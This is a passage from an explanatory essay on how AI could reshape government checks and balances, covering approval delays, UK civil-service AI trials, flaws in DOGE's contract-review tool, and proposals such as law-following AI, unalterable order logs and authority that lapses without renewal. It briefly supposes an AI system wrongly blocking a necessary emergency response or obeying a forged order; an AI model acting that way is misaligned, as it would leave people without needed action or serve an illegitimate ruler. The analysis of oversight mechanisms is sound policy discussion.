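Opponents of a coup might also have AI. Legislators could use it to examine emergency orders within minutes, much as professional staff helped Congress supervise presidents. But the government would probably still control the weapons and the most sensitive data. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to give several independent bodies access to powerful systems. Wider access would make it harder for one group to dominate the others, but it would also let more people misuse the systems. The White House accord concerns AI companies'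 internal controls, so it does little to settle who should control the government's own systems.

### The price of an approval

As AI speeds up other work, human approval takes up a larger share of the time a decision needs. If officials take 30 days to prepare a decision and a minister takes two days to approve it, her approval adds about 7% to the time. If AI prepares the decision in one day, her approval triples the time. The public still gets the decision in three days instead of 32, so the delay matters only when something depends on speed, such as stopping a cyberattack or keeping up with another country. In those cases officials will be under pressure to drop the approval. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value people give up by limiting AI, the harder they will try to get round the limit, so they consider such limits mostly stopgaps.

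AI can also reduce the time and money that checking takes. In 2025 the British government reported that Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents and maps into digital data, took three minutes per record in a trial, compared with one to two hours by hand. The government also said another tool, Consult, had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At three minutes per response, a person would need 2,500 hours to read them all.

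Time saved does not always lead to more or better work. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence in its own trial that time savings had improved productivity.

AI can make checks faster but also less reliable. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used AI to identify Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that might be cancelled. ProPublica found that the tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The British trials mainly measured time, so they are better evidence that AI can speed up paperwork than that it can judge projects well.

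Objectors can use AI too. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on a British service that would write an objection to a neighbour's planning application for £45. If AI halves the time officials need to read each objection but people send three times as many, officials will spend 50% more time reading objections.

AI might also help large groups reach agreement. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that reads people's opinions and drafts a statement they might all support. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. In the earlier example of ten households choosing a voting rule, requiring eight votes had the lowest total cost. If AI cut decision-making costs by three quarters, the best rule would require nine votes, and the total cost would fall from £20 to £7 per household. This assumes that AI reduces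 every part of the cost equally, but a better draft will not persuade a household that refuses to sign because it wants a bigger payment.

### Checks that do not stop action

Several proposals try to constrain an AI-equipped government without making it wait for approval at every step. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when they work for the government. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, he did not get the required signatures from the prime minister and cabinet. An AI system could easily have applied that rule by refusing to act until it had the signatures. But such a system might block a necessary response because a minister was unreachable, or carry out an illegal order because someone had forged a signature. Laws that depend on judging whether an emergency is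 real would be much harder to build in.

Governments could also record every order and what the AI system did in response. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Yoon falsified his martial law proclamation and later destroyed it. This would have been harder if a court had held a copy that nobody could alter. A record restrains the person giving an order only if that person expects somebody to act on it later. Officials who know that every decision is on file may also become too cautious, as agencies did when they padded environmental studies.

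Courts or auditors could review decisions after the government has acted. Suppose that checking a decision in advance causes a delay that does 5 units of harm, and that 1% of decisions are wrong. If a wrong decision does 50 units of harm before a court reverses it, skipping the advance check does 0.5 units of harm on average, so later review is better. If a wrong decision does 1,000 units of permanent harm, skipping the check does 10 units of harm on average, so checking first is better. Most grants and permits belong in the first group, while arresting the members of a parliament belongs in the second because it could remove the people who would carry out the review. Even in South Korea, the Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon, and his life sentence for rebellion was still under appeal in July 2026.

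A fourth option is to make a system's authority expire unless the legislature renews it. South Korean martial law continued until the Assembly voted to end it, so Yoon stood to gain by keeping members out. If martial law had expired after a day unless the Assembly voted to extend it, keeping members out would have ended it. A ruler whose AI systems obeyed only him could ignore the deadline, so another institution would have to be able to switch them off. A deadlocked legislature might also let a useful system lapse, such as one that defends hospitals against cyberattacks. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving long terms to such systems and short terms to systems that can arrest people or use force.
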